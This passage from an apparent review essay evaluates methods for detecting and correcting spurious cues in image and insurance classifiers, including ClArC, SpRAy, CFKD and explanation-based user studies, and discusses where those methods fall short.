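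A-ClArC worked very well on the coloured digits. Before the correction, the worst network classified only 10% of fully coloured test images correctly. Afterwards, all the networks did almost as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones, with an accuracy of about 99%.

When Anders and colleagues pasted the puzzle pattern onto every ImageNet test picture, the accuracy of the uncorrected network collapsed, while the corrected one was right about half the time. A-ClArC also clearly helped with the Chinese watermark on cartons. It made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark, but adding this watermark to other pictures had hardly affected the uncorrected network either. A cue can therefore form a distinct cluster and still have little influence on the predictions.

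### Skin lesions and shirt collars

Two further experiments used cues researchers already knew about, so they test the correction but not the search for cues. The first used ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which colourful plasters appear only in pictures of melanocytic nevi (harmless moles). A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer.

Anders and colleagues trained a network that reached 82% accuracy, then added the direction for plasters to its activations. Doing this in a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of a harmless mole from 0.51 to 0.94. The network evidently associated this direction with harmless moles. The same change in an earlier layer lowered the probability of the correct diagnosis to 0.30, and P-ClArC brought it back to 0.96.

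Part of this recovery is built into the method, because P-ClArC fixes the amount of v and so removes whatever the researchers have just added, even if v does not represent plasters. Anders and colleagues recognise this problem and also examined relevance maps of real pictures. After the correction in the late layer, the plasters lost relevance and the moles gained it. This is encouraging, but they calculated the probabilities from the training images and show only three relevance examples. A more direct test would be to place plasters next to cancerous lesions and count how many the network overlooks before and after the correction.

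The second experiment concerned a network that classified faces in the Adience collection as male or female with 94% accuracy. It used shirt collars as a sign of a man. This strategy can fail both conditions for validity, because a woman wearing a collar may get the wrong label and because the cue turns a stereotype into a rule. These are the effects of applying P-ClArC in the late layer:

| | Wrong predictions that became right | Right predictions that became wrong |
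|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Women | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The network had made few wrong predictions to begin with, so the left column looks better than the overall result. If the network was right for 94% of women, the correction fixed about two errors per 1,000 women and caused about eight new ones. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

The main reason seems to be that Anders and colleagues had to find the direction for collars from pictures of men, since few women in the collection wear one. This direction also captured other features, such as uncovered ears, and the method wrongly identified a pearl necklace and long hair as collars. A repair can therefore fail even when the strategy was correctly judged invalid, and it may leave the group it was meant to protect worse off.

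### Correcting models when counterexamples are rare

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, compares five correction methods under more difficult conditions. It uses five datasets, each with a cue that the model should use and a misleading one that it could use instead:

| Dataset | Valid cue | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
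| Smiling faces | Mouth | Strength of a watermark |
| Blond people | Hair colour | Gender |
| Breast tissue | Signs of cancer | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Ovarian follicles | Layers of cells | Size |

The follicle data were used unchanged, but the other datasets contain 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation, to choose the best version of the model. In one arrangement, the misleading cue matches the correct class in 98% of the images, so each class has only eight training images and two validation images in which it doesn't. A model that relied only on this cue would be right on 98% of the validation images, but on only half of a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of class and cue.

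The five methods intervene in different ways:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, using equally many images of each combination.
- Group DRO retrains the network with more emphasis on the combinations where it makes the largest errors.
- P-ClArC blocks the direction that represents the misleading cue.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
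- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters pictures until the prediction changes. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the altered picture really belongs to the new class. If it does not, the picture joins the training data with its old label.

All the methods except CFKD require labels that mark which images contain the misleading cue. The study tests each of these four methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy.

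The three explanation-based methods, CFKD and the two versions of ClArC, generally did better than the other two. CFKD improved the models most consistently, but it also receives additional information from the teacher, who has to know which changes matter. One of the study's two authors helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an unrelated group would be valuable.

SpRAy had difficulty labelling the images when the cues were complex or the counterexamples very rare. Even a few errors can be serious. In a class of 400 training images, 392 are ordinary and eight are counterexamples. If SpRAy labelled 98% of each kind correctly, it would find nearly all eight counterexamples but also mislabel about eight ordinary images as counterexamples, so about half of the images with that label would be wrong. Even with perfect labels, Deep Feature Reweighting would have few images to work with, because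 a balanced set drawn from the training data could contain only 32.

The small validation set makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. With two images of a rare combination, accuracy on that combination can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and changing one of those two predictions moves the average accuracy over the four combinations by 12.5 percentage points. The study finds that choosing settings and models with such a small validation set is unreliable. An analyst who suspects an invalid strategy should try to collect more counterexamples before choosing a correction method, even if this delays the correction.

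### The insurance model at Achmea

The evidence so far comes mostly from image benchmarks. For tables of customer data, the main practical example is Collaris and colleagues' work at Achmea, where data scientists applied StrategyAtlas to a model that automatically accepts car insurance applications. StrategyAtlas helped them realise that the model detected the characteristics of good customers, rather than detecting bad actors and rejecting them as they had believed.

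This difference could matter a great deal, because a model that recognises good customers may accept a fraudster who resembles one and turn away an honest applicant with an unusual profile. But the strategy may still be valid if an employee reviews the applications the model turns away, since an automatic acceptance model may be meant to look for clearly good customers. The insurer would have to check what happens to unusual applicants and whether it may lawfully use the characteristics of good customers.

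The data scientists then improved the production model, but Collaris and colleagues do not say how, and they give no figures for accuracy, fraud or wrongly rejected applicants. There was also no comparison group working without StrategyAtlas. The system's developers worked closely with Achmea and wrote the account themselves. Their account is good evidence that experienced users can learn something surprising from a strategy map, but weak evidence that the map improves insurance decisions.

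The project also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fraud model's strategy is valid. Insurers seldom know for certain which policies are fraudulent, so fraud models usually learn from the judgements of human experts. If those experts wrongly suspect a group of customers, the model can copy their bias, and the labels will seem to confirm its strategy. Checking the strategy would require information outside the dataset, such as the results of thorough investigations of randomly chosen policies.

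### Can people find a cue they do not suspect?

The fifth premise of the mapping idea is that a person can judge from the descriptions whether a strategy is valid. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) challenge this premise in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted misleading cues in image datasets, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who did not know what it was. The explanations showed which parts of an image, which concepts or which training images most influenced the prediction.

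None of the three kinds of explanation was effective at revealing the cues a model used, especially cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Explanations showing which parts of an image mattered also sometimes pointed to a cue the model did not use. An analyst who relies on these explanations can therefore miss a real flaw or report one that does not exist.

The padding case is a partial reply, because SpRAy revealed that cue by grouping relevance maps, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. Dreyer and colleagues also found that a network used blur to predict Windsor ties, and blur is close to the kind of cue that Adebayo and colleagues found hardest to detect. However, these individual successes don't show how many other cues the researchers overlooked, and the coloured digits and the 2026 comparison both suggest that grouping misses some.

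User studies have not settled this either, because participants in the black-border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues knew which flaw to look for. A fairer test would not tell analysts about the planted cues, and would count their false alarms as well as the cues they find. It should also include a second group that sees the same explanations without the map.

False alarms are the easier problem because removing the suspected cue from some cases and adding it to others usually shows whether the model relies on it, as with the source tag.

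Overlooked cues are harder to deal with, particularly if a cue appears in nearly every case of a class. The map may then show a single, unremarkable cluster because there is no contrasting group. In the breast tissue data, the colour cast covers the whole image. If all the pictures of cancer came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, the clusters within each class would not separate the colour from the disease. The analyst would need pictures of both cancerous and healthy tissue from the same hospital, or from a third one, to discover that the model had learned to recognise the laboratory.
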